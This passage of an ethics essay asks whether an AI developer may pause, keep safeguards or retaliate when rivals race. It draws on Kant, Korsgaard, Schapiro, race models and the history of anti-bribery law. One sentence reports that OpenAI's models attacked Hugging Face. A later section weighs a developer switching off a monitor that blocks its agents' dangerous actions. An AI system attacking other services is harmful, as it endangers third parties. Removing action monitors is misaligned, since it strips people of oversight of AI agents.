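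Following Regan's principle gives the better figure in each column of the table above. Four willing developers should pause together, which yields 60 rather than 45, even though the fifth will race. If only three are willing, they should keep building carefully, which yields 40 rather than 10, and a developer that is truly alone should do the same. Its rivals' defection changes what it should do, but it may not assume they will defect without asking them. The willing developers' duties come from what they can achieve together rather than from fair play, so these duties exist even if nobody has yet made a sacrifice.

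Podgorski discusses a case from the philosopher David Estlund in which two surgeons, Slice and Patch, each have an essential part in an operation. Each goes to play golf instead, knowing that the other won't turn up. Podgorski doubts that Slice acts wrongly by staying away, because cutting the patient open with nobody to finish the operation would be futile at best. Regan's approach suggests that both surgeons are still open to criticism, because neither was ready to operate or tried to find out whether the other could be persuaded.

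Regan's principle requires a developer to know which others are willing to cooperate, and a company can pretend to be willing. If a developer stops but its partners secretly carry on, it is pausing alone. When there are no willing partners, the principle has the same implications as act-consequentialism, so it permits lying or breaking promises whenever that would do a little more good. Podgorski suggests that this might not bother Regan, who may have wanted only a modest extension of act-consequentialism that could handle cooperation. But it will matter a good deal to anyone who turned to rules to protect promises.

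### Three maxims about pausing

Immanuel Kant also asked what would happen if everyone acted alike, though he didn't add up the consequences. His Formula of Universal Law forbids acting on a maxim that one could not at the same time will to be a universal law. A maxim is the principle a person acts on, and it includes the act, the circumstances and the purpose.

Philosophers disagree about how the test works. In *The Right to Lie*, Korsgaard (1986) gives it a practical reading, on which a maxim fails if the act would no longer achieve its purpose once everybody used it for that purpose. Kant's example is a person who gets cash by falsely promising to repay it. This works only because most people don't do it. If everyone short of money did, lenders would stop believing such promises and nobody could get cash that way.

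The maxim "Pause when the model is unsafe, in order to prevent a catastrophe" easily passes Kant's test, since pausing serves that purpose better when every developer does it. But this shows only that a developer *may* pause. Showing that it must would require showing that the maxim of carrying on fails. The pausing maxim also passes when pausing alone would be a disaster, because the test concerns a world in which everyone pauses. Podgorski therefore extends his objection to Kant, and Rumbold's *The ideal worlds objection* (2024) lists Kant's formula among the influential theories under threat.

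"Pause only if rivals do" can work or fail as a rule for every developer, depending on what is meant by it. Suppose a developer wants a safe pause without losing its place in the race. If it means to stop *after* its rivals, and all five developers adopt the same maxim, each waits for the others and nobody stops. If it means to stop *with* its rivals at an agreed moment, the maxim works when all five adopt it. A company that says it would pause if others did should therefore say whether it means after them or with them.

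The developer's purpose also matters. If it cares only about keeping its place, five companies that each wait forever for the others to stop all succeed. For such cases, Kant has a further test: whether a person could will such a world without contradicting their own will. A developer that believes unsafe models could kill everyone, including its own staff, can hardly will a world in which no company ever stops. But a maxim that fails only this further test violates what Kant calls an imperfect duty, which sets a goal without specifying exactly how much anyone must do towards it.

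The maxim "match the least careful rival" fails if its purpose is to win customers from companies that spend more on safety. Once everyone matches, no such companies remain to undercut, so the maxim defeats its own purpose, as the false promise does. If the purpose is only to avoid losing customers, the maxim passes, because everyone's costs fall together. The extra danger to the public does not affect the result. *Korsgaard on Griffith and Williams* acknowledges a similar difficulty. The practical reading suits acts that rely on a convention, such as promising, but murder gets rid of an enemy however many people commit it. Skipping a safety test likewise saves money however many companies do it.

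A narrower description of the maxim can change the verdict again. Suppose a rival gives away dangerous information and the fifth developer removes its own filter against the same information. The developer could describe its maxim as matching its rival, or as dropping a precaution that no longer protects anyone. The narrower maxim passes, because if every developer acted on it, none would be the first to release the information.

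A company can't choose the more flattering description, because Kant's test applies to the maxim it really acts on. One way to identify that maxim is to ask whether the company would keep the filter if it still protected people but cost a lot of money. If not, its maxim was to match its rivals, or perhaps just to save money.

### Korsgaard on becoming a tool of evil

In Kant's most notorious example, a murderer comes to the door and asks whether his intended victim is inside. Kant concluded in a 1797 essay that lying to him would be wrong. Korsgaard takes this as the clearest case of a wider problem with Kant's ethics, which seems to leave people powerless when others do evil.

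Korsgaard argues that Kant's Formula of Universal Law allows you to lie to a murderer who asks where his victim is. Such a murderer normally hides his purpose and assumes that you don't know it, so he would believe you even if everyone lied to murderers. If he announces his purpose, the argument fails, and she thinks you should refuse to answer. But Kant also had a Formula of Humanity, which forbids treating people merely as means. She takes it to rule out all lies, along with any other act that the other person could not possibly agree to because it works only if they don't know what is going on or can't stop it.

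Korsgaard uses the conflict to build a two-level theory, modelled on Rawls's division between ideal and nonideal theory. The Formula of Humanity is the standard for everyday life. You may depart from it when keeping to it would make you "a tool of evil", but it remains a goal and a guide to the least objectionable response. The Formula of Universal Law holds even in the worst circumstances. She compares this with Kant's view that a nation that loves peace need not be pacifist, but should fight its wars in ways that keep peace possible.

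Her reading of Kant is disputed. *Kantian Maxims and Lying* argues that the Formula of Universal Law forbids lying as well. Nisenbaum (2025), in *Getting at the Root of Evil*, points out that Kant's essay treats the lie as a wrong to humanity in general, not to the murderer, because it undermines the rule of law. These objections count against attributing the two-level theory to Kant, but the theory could still be a good one.

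Korsgaard's argument would not give a developer much freedom to retaliate. She bases the right to resist on the wrongdoer's use of deception or force, not on how bad his aims are. If a rival openly releases powerful models because it honestly believes they are safe, it has neither deceived nor forced the developer, so her argument gives the developer no right to deceive it. She also thinks that when others seem mistaken, we owe it to them to assume they have reasons and to argue with them. In her view, people should not act on the assumption that others will behave badly, which is a problem for a company that loosens its promises because it predicts that its rivals will defect.

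The case would be different if the rival had signed an agreement to pause and was secretly training a model. Suppose the companies in the agreement tell one another their release dates, and the cheat uses the honest developer's dates to time its own launches. The cheat is then using the developer's honesty to break the agreement, so the developer may stop giving it dates. On Korsgaard's view, the developer could perhaps even give false dates, but refusing to give any is closer to the ideal. The developer should also remain willing to resume sharing dates with the rival.

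The philosopher J. G. Fichte, a contemporary of Kant's, would rule out the false dates. Nisenbaum explains that Fichte thought you should tell the murderer that you owe him no answer, urge him to give up his plan, and warn him that you will otherwise defend his victim. A developer could similarly confront the cheat in public and go to a regulator. Korsgaard agrees that openness would be the best way to deal with a murderer if it worked. It is more likely to work on a company that has customers, staff and a reputation to lose.

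### Schapiro on rules that have lost their point

A developer may sometimes be unsure whether an honest act still counts as cooperation. Tamar Schapiro addresses this problem in *Kantian rigorism and mitigating circumstances* (2006), where she argues that actions that are right in themselves can become corrupted in bad circumstances. Williams (2018), in *The social creation of morality and complicity in collective harms*, explains her idea through the difference between the letter of a moral rule and its spirit. People tell the truth as part of dealing with one another in good faith, so someone who honestly tells a murderer where his intended victim is hiding follows the letter of the rule but betrays its spirit.

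Ordinary wrongdoing doesn't have this effect. Williams gives the example of friends, who can neglect each other, and even be disloyal now and then, and still be friends. You can complain, or let it pass and hope for better. But if a friend has really betrayed you, carrying on as before no longer means the same thing, and may only help them to exploit you.

Suppose five developers share reports of dangerous failures in their models, and one often sends its reports late. The other four have reason to complain, but they should keep reporting because the exchange still serves its purpose. Now suppose instead that four of the five send invented reports and joined only to tell legislators that the industry is policing itself. If the fifth keeps sending honest reports to the group, it helps make that false claim believable.

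For such cases Schapiro recommends a "surrogate", a different act that honours the ideal behind the rule. The fifth developer could leave the exchange and give its reports to independent evaluators or a public agency. It would have good reason to regret this, because the original arrangement was better, but it could still have done the right thing. An act that served only the developer's profits, such as keeping its failures secret, wouldn't qualify as a surrogate.

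It can be hard to tell betrayal from ordinary cheating. A cheat usually needs the practice to survive, as a card sharp needs other people to play by the rules. If one developer out of five invents its reports, it is exploiting an exchange that still works for the others, and the honest developers' reports still mean what they did before. *Compliance, Complicity, and the Nature of Nonideal Conditions* (Schapiro, 2003) is therefore more useful to a developer whose partners have deprived an arrangement of its purpose than to one that has caught a single rival cheating.

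### The limit on using innocent people

Korsgaard and Schapiro both loosen a person's duties to stop wrongdoers from exploiting them. That reason does not justify treating innocent third parties as means. Korsgaard allows you to lie to the murderer because of what he is doing to you, which does not justify lying to his neighbours. Schapiro's surrogate has to uphold decent relations between people, and sacrificing a bystander seems unlikely to do that.

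This limit rules out some responses to careless rivals. For example, a company might release an untested model to learn from its customers' accidents. Those customers could not possibly agree to this in Korsgaard's sense unless they knew about it and had some power to refuse, and bystanders would usually have neither. This is true whatever rivals are doing. It is less clear that a company uses people as means when it ignores a risk to them, because its plan would work just as well if they didn't exist. A Kantian would need to object to that on other grounds, such as a duty not to endanger others.

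The table applies each view to a developer whose four rivals are racing.

| View | Should it pause alone? | May it match its rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules judged at full compliance | It may, even if the result is a disaster | Possibly, because a rule that allows retaliation can tie for best |
| Hooker | Yes if the best code says so, unless pausing would be disastrous | Not just because they race |
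| Ridge | Not with the table's original figures, but yes if a universal pause is valuable enough | Only if a rule allowing it does best on average |
| Parfit's test at every level | No answer in the example | No answer unless one rule is best at every level |
| Regan | Only if that has the best results once it has looked for willing partners | Only if that has the best results |
| Kant's universal law | It may | Not to undercut careful companies; otherwise it depends on the maxim |
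| Korsgaard | Yes if the ideal requires it, unless pausing would make it a tool of evil | Not by using innocent people |
| Schapiro | Yes if the pause still serves its point; otherwise it should find a surrogate | Not by using innocent people |

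## Can holding back alone make the outcome worse?

Even if a general pause would be best, a pause by one developer while its rivals carry on may not be an improvement. It brings the world a little closer to one in which everybody pauses, but getting closer to the best situation does not reliably make things better. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved this in 1956, in what they called the general theory of second best.

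### The theorem of the second best

Economists had already shown that, under strict conditions, perfectly competitive markets would be efficient, meaning that no change could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. Real economies never meet all the conditions, and a policy of meeting as many as possible can make a country worse off. Suppose one company makes all of a country's steel, its mills pollute, and the government has no way to tax the smoke. Breaking up the company would create competition, which is one of the conditions, but it would also make steel cheaper. People would then buy more steel and the mills would give off more smoke, so the country might be better off with the monopoly.

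Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, separates the mathematics of the theorem from the economics. The aim is to choose x₁, x₂, …, xₙ to maximise F, which measures how good the outcome is, within a limit G(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 on what is possible. If Fᵢ is the rate at which F changes as xᵢ increases, and Gᵢ is the same rate for G, the best outcome satisfies these optimality conditions:

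Fᵢ / Fₙ = Gᵢ / Gₙ, for every i from 1 to n − 1

The left side is the rate at which one thing can replace another without making the outcome better or worse. The right side is the rate at which one can actually be traded for the other. If the two rates differ, some swap would improve the outcome. For example, a developer that could become safer by moving an hour of staff time from security to testing has not yet found the best division of that time.

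Something may prevent one of these conditions from holding, so that F₁ / Fₙ = k × G₁ / Gₙ, where k is not 1. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that the best remaining outcome then usually breaks the other conditions too. In their words, the others, "although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable". The main exception is when F and G are separable, which roughly means that the value and cost of each thing don't depend on the amounts of the rest.

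Wiens extends the theorem to political ideals. If a society can't strike the ideal balance between freedom and security, he argues, it should not necessarily keep the ideal balance between freedom and equality, even if it can. The theorem doesn't depend on his numerical example, which is less convincing than the general result. Both balances in the example come down to the same equation (freedom equals twice the square of equality times security), so a society that breaks one has also broken the other.

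He also shows that some obstacles cause no such trouble. If a society can't reach the ideal level of equality, for instance, the ideal balance between freedom and security still holds. A rival that refuses to slow down is an obstacle of this kind, because it fixes the level of its own caution. The developer can then follow the same rule as before, which is to keep pausing as long as another week does more good than harm. The number of weeks may change, though, because the good and harm of another week depend on what the rival is doing.

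Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, adds that the theorem doesn't show that we should give up on approaching an ideal. If we describe outcomes by things that are good in themselves, and more of each is always better, the best achievable outcome may well be the one closest to the ideal. A pause is valuable for the safety it produces, not in itself, so a developer should aim to get as close to safety as it can, whether or not that means pausing.

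So a developer can't justify pausing alone just by pointing out that everyone would pause in the best outcome. But the theorem of the second best doesn't justify racing either. Racing isn't part of the best outcome, and two developers without safeguards could easily be worse than one. A company that cites the theorem still has to estimate what its own pause would do.

### A careful developer and a careless rival

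Suppose two developers are competing to build an AI so powerful that only the first one matters. If the careful developer is first, the risk of catastrophe is 2%. If its careless rival is first, the risk is 10%. The total risk is

R = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

where *p* is the chance that the careful developer is first, *c* is its risk and *d* is its rival's.

| What happens | Chance the careful developer is first | Its risk | Rival's risk | Total risk |
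|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 60% | 2% | 10% | 5.2% |
| Long pause, rival carries on as before | 30% | 1% | 10% | 7.3% |
| Long pause, rival becomes more careful | 30% | 1% | 6% | 4.5% |
| Equally useful pause that costs little of the lead | 55% | 1% | 10% | 5.05% |

The long pause halves the developer's own risk but raises the total risk, because the careless rival now wins 70% of the time instead of 40%. If the rival's risk stays at 10%, the pause lowers the total risk only if the developer keeps a better than roughly 53% chance of being first. If that chance falls to 30%, the pause can reduce it only if the rival, under less pressure, gets its risk below 7%.

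The same formula gives a rule for short pauses. At the starting point, each percentage point of *p* that the developer gives up adds 0.08 points to the total risk, because the rival is 8 points more dangerous. To offset this, the developer has to cut its own risk by about 0.13 points. If the rival were equally careful, losing ground would not raise the total risk, and the developer could pause for as long as it was still making its model safer. A careless rival can therefore be a reason for a shorter pause.

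All of this assumes that only the first AI matters. Suppose instead that both developers will release powerful models, and either model could independently cause a catastrophe. The total risk is then 1 − (0.98 × 0.90), or 11.8%, without the pause and 1 − (0.99 × 0.90), or 10.9%, with it. The order in which they finish doesn't affect the total risk, and the pause lowers it even if the rival never slows down.

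A developer that thinks a lone pause would backfire must therefore explain why being first matters so much. One reason, according to Amodei, is that carefully built AI is likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly. If so, the world is safer when the careful developer's model arrives first. But the developer would have to use the model for defence, and a lead of a few weeks might be too short to prepare that defence.

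### What the race models assume

Economists and political scientists have built more detailed models of such races. In an early one, *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first AI and can get there faster by skimping on safety. The danger can grow with the number of teams and the enmity between them, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. It can also grow when teams know more about one another's progress.

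Staying in the race can lead rivals to take more risk, which complicates the case for staying. In the two-developer example, the total risk is 5.2% when both compete. If the careful developer dropped out and the rival, now without a competitor, cut its own risk from 10% to 5%, the total risk would fall slightly, to 5%.

Falling behind can also change how a rival behaves. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that each choose when to deploy a dangerous technology. Waiting lets them learn to use it more safely. A more powerful version improves a state's odds of winning but raises the risk of a disaster for both sides. When the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard doesn't sacrifice safety for a chance of winning, and the risk of disaster rises if it catches up. When they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly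 close, it does make that sacrifice, and the risk falls if it catches up.

A leader that pauses lets the laggard catch up, which in this model can be dangerous or helpful, depending on the opponent. AI companies presumably mind losing to one another less than hostile states do, which would make catching up more dangerous, although a struggling company may also feel desperate.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger comes from the leading firm outrunning safety research. A leader that slows down therefore reduces the danger until its rival catches up, even if the rival never slows. In one of their examples, a leader that does this and then resumes racing earns about 1.5% less than one that races throughout, so a firm that cares only about profit won't do it. When the danger is high enough, slowing down briefly becomes profitable even against a rival that always races. If the rival is willing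 to stop once it has caught up, the leader's slowdown can lead to a permanently safe pace for both.

Roussel and colleagues also describe a front-runner that may pause while the laggard races, and they give racing a 15% chance of catastrophe. Uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing rational in more cases, because the prize for racing may not exist.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the most direct estimate of what one company's restraint achieves. It models three equally careful labs in a dangerous period, which begins when AI can do the engineering work of AI research and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A lab that finishes early is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins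 all three. Gan sets the model up so that racing labs spend 50% of their computing power on capability research and face a 75% chance of catastrophe.

| Share of computing power that one lab spends on capabilities | Its two rivals' share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if a common rule held all three to the first lab's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
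| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

The last row is close to a complete halt. A lab that halts alone achieves only 27% of the reduction a common rule would, but it still cuts the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points. Most of that cut comes from the lab's own restraint, since the chance would still have fallen to about 61% if its rivals had stayed at 50%.

The rivals' response depends on what they stand to win. When one lab drops back, each of the others has a better chance of winning the prize, and so more to lose from a catastrophe. But getting further ahead may also be worth more to them. If one of three labs holds back slightly, the other two slow down when the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would have anyway, and speed up when it is worth less.

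Delay helps in Gan's model only because labs keep learning about safety. Without that learning, going slower would just mean spending more months with dangerous systems, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the labs down. Because computing power keeps growing, a lab that halves its research share extends its time in the dangerous period only from 18 months to 22.1.

The 75% figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan calls the calibration illustrative. In surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites, the typical estimate is 5 to 10%. The direction of the result is more informative than its size. Among equally careful labs, one lab's restraint lowers the danger even when the others keep going.

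### Does the least careful developer set the pace?

Anthropic argues against pausing alone because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, which could make the world less safe. The commercial part of this argument is plausible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. But a company's loss of market share doesn't necessarily make the world less safe, and Anthropic's argument depends on both happening.

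To "set the pace" can mean to lead the field or to determine how fast it moves. If the fastest developer stops, the next fastest takes the lead but doesn't have to go any faster than before. It may well go slower, since Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A lone pause is therefore more likely to let a careless developer lead than to make it hurry, so the harm would have to come from that developer's carelessness.

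The models in Gan and in Fudenberg and Koh can't test this, because they treat equally advanced companies as equally dangerous. The two-developer example allows for carelessness, and the argument can succeed there without a very large difference between the companies. The long pause raises the total risk whenever the rival's risk is above 3%, compared with the careful developer's 2%. But the argument also requires that being first matters, that the pause greatly reduces the developer's chance of being first, and that the rival doesn't become more careful. Anthropic's argument describes a real possibility, but it is too general to show that any particular pause would do harm.

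The argument that holding back alone makes the outcome worse is weakest for short pauses by a company with a lead. A developer that is three months ahead can stop for six weeks and still be ahead, provided its rivals don't speed up. The argument is strongest for a long pause by a company that is level with a much more reckless rival.

It also leaves out how racing affects the developers themselves. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would probably shorten the time available for alignment work, divert money from safety research, and make it harder for competitors to cooperate on safety. In the two-developer example, suppose the careful developer speeds up instead of pausing. Its chance of being first rises from 60% to 75%, but its own risk rises from 2% to 5%. The rival speeds up in response, and its risk rises from 10% to 13%. The total risk then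 rises from 5.2% to 7%. Even if speeding up guaranteed that the careful developer would be first, the total would fall only from 5.2% to 5%.

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, argues that the reason to race for superintelligence is also a reason not to. If superintelligence would give its owner overwhelming power, a rival state has good reason to start a war before it loses the race, and the builder has good reason to fear losing control of the system. Both dangers grow with the power at stake. This is a strong argument for mutual restraint, but it doesn't show that a state should stop if its opponent certainly won't.

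Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts that winning the race would be decisive are more useful to a developer considering a lone pause. If several companies will end up with powerful AI whoever gets there first, the situation is closer to the version of the example in which both models pose a risk, and the pause helps. Both their argument and Anthropic's depend on how much it matters who is first and whether rivals respond to restraint by racing less.

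### When every developer thinks it is the careful one

The case against pausing alone requires a developer to believe that its rivals are more dangerous than it is. Any developer can believe this, even if it is no safer than its rivals, because people tend to overrate themselves.

Suppose two developers each have a 50% chance of being first. Each thinks its own risk is 2% and the other's is 10%, but both risks are actually 6%. Each considers a pause that would halve both its own risk and its chance of being first. By each developer's figures, pausing alone would raise the total risk from 6% to 7.75%, so neither pauses. Given the actual risks, either one could have lowered the total from 6% to 5.25% by pausing alone, and if both had paused, the total would have been 3%.

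When two developers are equally dangerous, a pause that makes one safer can't raise the total danger unless it makes the other more dangerous, however far behind the pausing developer falls. A developer should therefore be much more confident about how dangerous it is compared with its rivals than about the benefits of its own pause. Outsiders with access to both companies are better placed to make that comparison than either company.

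The prospect of profit also makes it easy for a racing company to believe that its own pause would be bad for the world, though some companies that believe this will be right. In Gan's model, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the danger by at least 33 times as much as the three labs would require if they decided together. Most of the difference comes from the chance of winning the prize.

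### Do rivals copy restraint?

Anthropic also has a more hopeful theory about its rivals, the "Race to the Top." In Amodei's account, this means showing by example that responsible practices are possible and using competition for staff and customers to spread them, rather than building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. He thinks this works better for a company in the lead, though it still works to some extent for others.

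The idea of a race to the top is hard to reconcile with the case against a lone pause. If rivals copy Anthropic's good practices, they might copy a pause, and if they ignore a pause, they might ignore other good practices too. Anthropic can reply that rivals copy practices that require little sacrifice, and that using an outside evaluator sets a company back much less than losing three months of progress. This distinction is reasonable, but it means the race to the top works least well for restraint that slows a company down, which is the kind that matters most here.

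Race models also support the worry that rivals will use a safety gain to take more risk. Stafford and colleagues find that a small safety improvement can increase the total danger by tempting states to deploy riskier versions of a technology, whereas larger improvements reduce it. In Gan's model, when safety research becomes more productive, the labs race faster, which cancels 26% to 34% of the gain. The rest remains, so the research is still worth sharing.

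Experiments offer some evidence that people follow a good example. In some versions of the public goods game, one member contributes first and the others see how much before they decide. In 2003 Erling Moxnes and Eline van der Heijden reported a version in which players could make money by investing in something that hurt the whole group. Followers invested about 13% less when a leader set a good example than when there was no leader, so most of the harmful investment continued.

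Jan Potters, Martin Sefton and Lise Vesterlund found in 2007 that when only the leader knew how valuable contributing was, followers took a generous contribution as a sign that it was worthwhile, and gave more. When everybody already knew, going first didn't raise contributions. A developer that has seen worrying behaviour in an unreleased model is in a similar position to the informed leader. By giving up revenue, it can show that it takes the danger seriously, which is more convincing than a warning that costs nothing. But rivals with similar models may already know as much and have decided to go on.

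Players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Across 2,888 choices by 338 people, the odds that a player chose unsafe development nearly doubled if their opponent had done so in the previous round. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead. A developer that paused alone could therefore make its rivals more cautious, both by setting a safe example and by letting them catch up. However, the researchers looked for these patterns only after the data had failed to support their preregistered hypotheses, so the findings need to be replicated. Each player also risked only their own winnings, whereas a careless developer endangers everyone.

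Anthropic declined to pause in August 2026, days before OpenAI paused, and then announced a training delay of its own at the end of November. It may have been following OpenAI's example, but the two companies may also have slowed down independently because they faced the same danger. When Amodei called for slower progress in September, his reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face.

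Other developers have voiced more support for restraint than they have shown in practice. Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, soon backed Amodei's call. On 29 September, while OpenAI's second pause was still in force, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. As Gan points out, the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone may go. That is what one would expect if rivals copy only the less demanding kinds of restraint. Even for these kinds, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence that the safety measures several leading developers have adopted voluntarily work in the long term.

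## May a firm bribe when its competitors bribe?

Other companies complained that good conduct put them at a disadvantage long before AI developers did. In 1977 the United States made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials, while many foreign competitors remained free to do so. American exporters spent the next twenty years arguing that they were losing contracts to companies that paid bribes.

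### A ban that bound only one side

The Watergate scandal led to the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act. Brewster (2017), in *Enforcing the FCPA*, explains that investigators found American companies secretly paying politicians at home and abroad. The aircraft maker Lockheed, which was relying on a $250 million government loan to avoid bankruptcy, had given foreign officials more than $100 million. Members of Congress thought bribery was wrong, but they worried more that such scandals would bring down friendly governments and discredit capitalism during the Cold War.

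Germany, the United Kingdom and other exporting countries allowed companies to bribe foreign officials and let them deduct the bribes from their taxes. In a 1981 US government survey, more than 30% of the companies that did business abroad said American companies had lost foreign business because of the US ban on such bribes.

Congress kept the law, but officials barely enforced it, bringing only 40 cases between 1977 and 1996. Brewster argues that this was deliberate and meant to keep the cost to American companies low while the government tried to get other countries to adopt the same rule. An attempt at the United Nations failed, partly because governments disagreed about whether every payment to South Africa's apartheid regime should count as illicit. Some companies lobbied for repeal, but others, led by General Electric, lobbied for a treaty.

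In 1997, the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, signed a convention that requires each of them to make foreign bribery a crime. American officials brought 428 cases in the next twenty years, and foreign companies received seven of the ten largest penalties. Brewster concludes that the United States could enforce its own bribery law vigorously only once it could also pursue its companies' competitors.

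The convention was probably not the only cause. Christensen, Maffett and Rauter's *Policeman for the World* (2020) finds almost no cases against foreign companies before 2005, and also credits new ways of settling cases and stricter accounting rules. Many other signatories did little. Brewster reported in 2014 that well over half had never prosecuted one of their own citizens or companies for foreign bribery.

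This history only partly supports acting alone. Brewster thinks the convention would almost certainly not exist without the American law, which gave American companies a reason to want their competitors bound too. But the United States never really tested what would happen if one country strictly enforced such a ban alone.

### The level-playing-field argument

Suppose a health minister invites bids to build a hospital. An honest company would build a good one for 100 million dollars. Its rival would build a worse one for 110 million, and offers the minister a bribe of 5 million. If the honest company refuses to match the bribe, the rival wins, the minister still gets the 5 million, and the public pays more for a worse hospital. If it pays the bribe and adds the cost to its price, the public gets the better hospital for 105 million. Only the rival seems to gain from the honest company's refusal.

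A law that binds only companies from the honest company's country appears to make this worse. Christensen and colleagues describe a 1989 model by the economists Beck and Maher in which a ban covers only some of the companies that pay bribes. The companies under the ban invest less, but if enough others can take their place, the total amount of bribery hardly changes.

This is a good argument, but companies can draw three different conclusions from it: that they are allowed to bribe too, that their competitors have treated them unfairly, or that governments should bind everyone to the same rule. The hospital case clearly supports the last two. Likewise, a runner who keeps losing to competitors on steroids can complain and ask for drug tests, but isn't entitled to take steroids.

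To conclude from this that it may bribe, the honest company has to claim that its bribe makes no difference. For this one contract, the bribe may indeed make no difference, or may even improve the outcome. But the minister is selling a decision that belongs to the public, and each company that pays him takes part in the sale. The citizens can object to the honest company's bribe even if another company would have paid one. The minister also learns that even the most reluctant bidder will pay, and may ask for 10 million next time.

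Some bribes may still be justified. Griffiths and Crisp examine four cases of attempted bribery and argue that, on a plausible ethical view, a business leader might be right to pay. For example, a company might pay a corrupt customs officer to release a shipment of insulin before it spoils. But the patients' need would justify that payment even if no competitor had bribed anyone.

### Green's five conditions

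The ethicist Ronald Green asked when other people's bad behaviour really does justify joining in. Green's *When is "Everyone's Doing It" A Moral Justification?* (1991) proposes five conditions, which in outline are:

- Refusing to join in would seriously harm you or your firm, and you have no better way to avoid that harm.
- Joining in would not do comparable or greater harm to others.
- Joining in would not encourage others to behave badly.
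- Refusing would not discourage others from behaving badly.
- Refusing would itself lead to serious and unavoidable harm to other people.

The final condition applies to people who join in for the sake of others, and Green qualifies it. He discusses a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams in which a murderer offers to spare twenty people if you kill one. Counting lives favours accepting, but Green replies that accepting would invite others to use people as agents of violence in the same way. He thinks we should consider what our conduct would encourage if everyone knew about it and treated it as a rule. He criticises Glover for considering only the conduct's direct effects and its effects on the agent's character.

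Few bribes would meet these conditions. A large construction company that loses the hospital contract can bid for other work, so its loss is neither very serious nor unavoidable. A small company whose only customers are corrupt ministries might have to bribe or close. Even then, paying would encourage ministers to demand more bribes and other companies to pay them. Green adds that refusing to pay can protect a firm from future extortion.

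Richard De George rejected the whole approach in *Green and Everybody's Doing It* (1991). He noted that children try this excuse on their parents without success, and that Abraham asked God to spare Sodom for the sake of ten just men, not because anyone was just for doing what the rest did. That is a fair reply to someone who cites only the number of people doing something. Green's conditions are harder to dismiss because they concern how other people's behaviour changes the consequences of refusing. For example, a refusal might ruin the person who refuses and protect nobody.

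### Business as a game of poker

Albert Carr defended a much more permissive view in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1968. In the passages collected in *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*, he compares deception in business to bluffing in poker, which "does not reflect on the morality of the bluffer". He argues that business is impersonal, like a game, so its ethics are "game ethics", different from those of religion. On this view, an executive who bluffs in a negotiation can still be honest at home.

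The comparison with poker works best when both sides expect bluffing. A seller who calls a price "final" and then lowers it does the buyer little injustice. The comparison works badly for bribery, since poker players may bluff one another but may not bribe the dealer. Poker players also choose to play, know the rules and can lose only what they bet, whereas the patients in the badly built hospital never agreed to take part.

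Carr's view also depends on how much a company has to lose by being honest. *Albert Carr "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?"*, an outline for a philosophy course, attributes to him the claim that survival or success in business requires bluffing, and notes that survival and success are very different. A company has a better case for bluffing when it is trying to survive than when it is trying to increase its profits.

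An AI developer that misleads its rivals about a release date may be following rules that they all accept. It can't use that defense if it misleads the public about a dangerous test result, because the public isn't part of that competition.

### A developer that switches off a safeguard

Suppose the fifth developer from the opening example runs a monitor that checks what its AI agents do online and blocks dangerous actions. The monitor slows the agents down. The four rivals have switched off their monitors, and customers are leaving the fifth developer for faster agents. Could the fifth developer use Green's conditions to justify switching off its own monitor?

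The developer would first have to show that the loss of customers is serious and that it has no better way to prevent that loss. Green asks for a "reasonable and impartial weighing" of the alternatives, which here include making the monitor faster, cutting prices and accepting lower profits for a while. A company that can raise billions from investors will struggle to show this.

Even if it can, the prospect of losing customers probably doesn't justify risking strangers' lives. If the developers' accidents are independent, switching off the monitor adds nearly as much danger as it would if rivals had kept theirs on.

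Switching off the monitor would also set a bad example. Other companies might learn that they can remove a safeguard as soon as competitors do, and a developer that had been about to restore its monitor might change its mind. If the fifth developer instead keeps its monitor and some customers stay, its rivals learn that some customers will accept a slightly slower product. They may not act on this, but the fifth developer can't assume that its refusal will have no effect on them.

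The developer's best remaining argument is that its own decline would endanger other people by leaving the field to careless companies. Green takes this kind of reasoning seriously, but he gives the example of Jewish councils under German occupation, whose members often argued that they had to cooperate with the Germans to prevent even worse suffering. Green thinks their logic was valid but their factual assumptions usually proved tragically wrong. The councils acted under a threat of mass murder, which no AI company faces. The example still shows that the argument depends heavily on the prediction that refusing would be worse, and a developer that makes this prediction should be able to say why it expects its cooperation to help.

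A developer has a better case for removing a filter on dangerous information that rivals already give away. Removing it may harm almost nobody, provided the developer has checked that people can get the same information elsewhere. To avoid encouraging others to remove their filters, it could announce what it has found and promise to restore its filter if its rivals restore theirs.

### What the ban cost American companies

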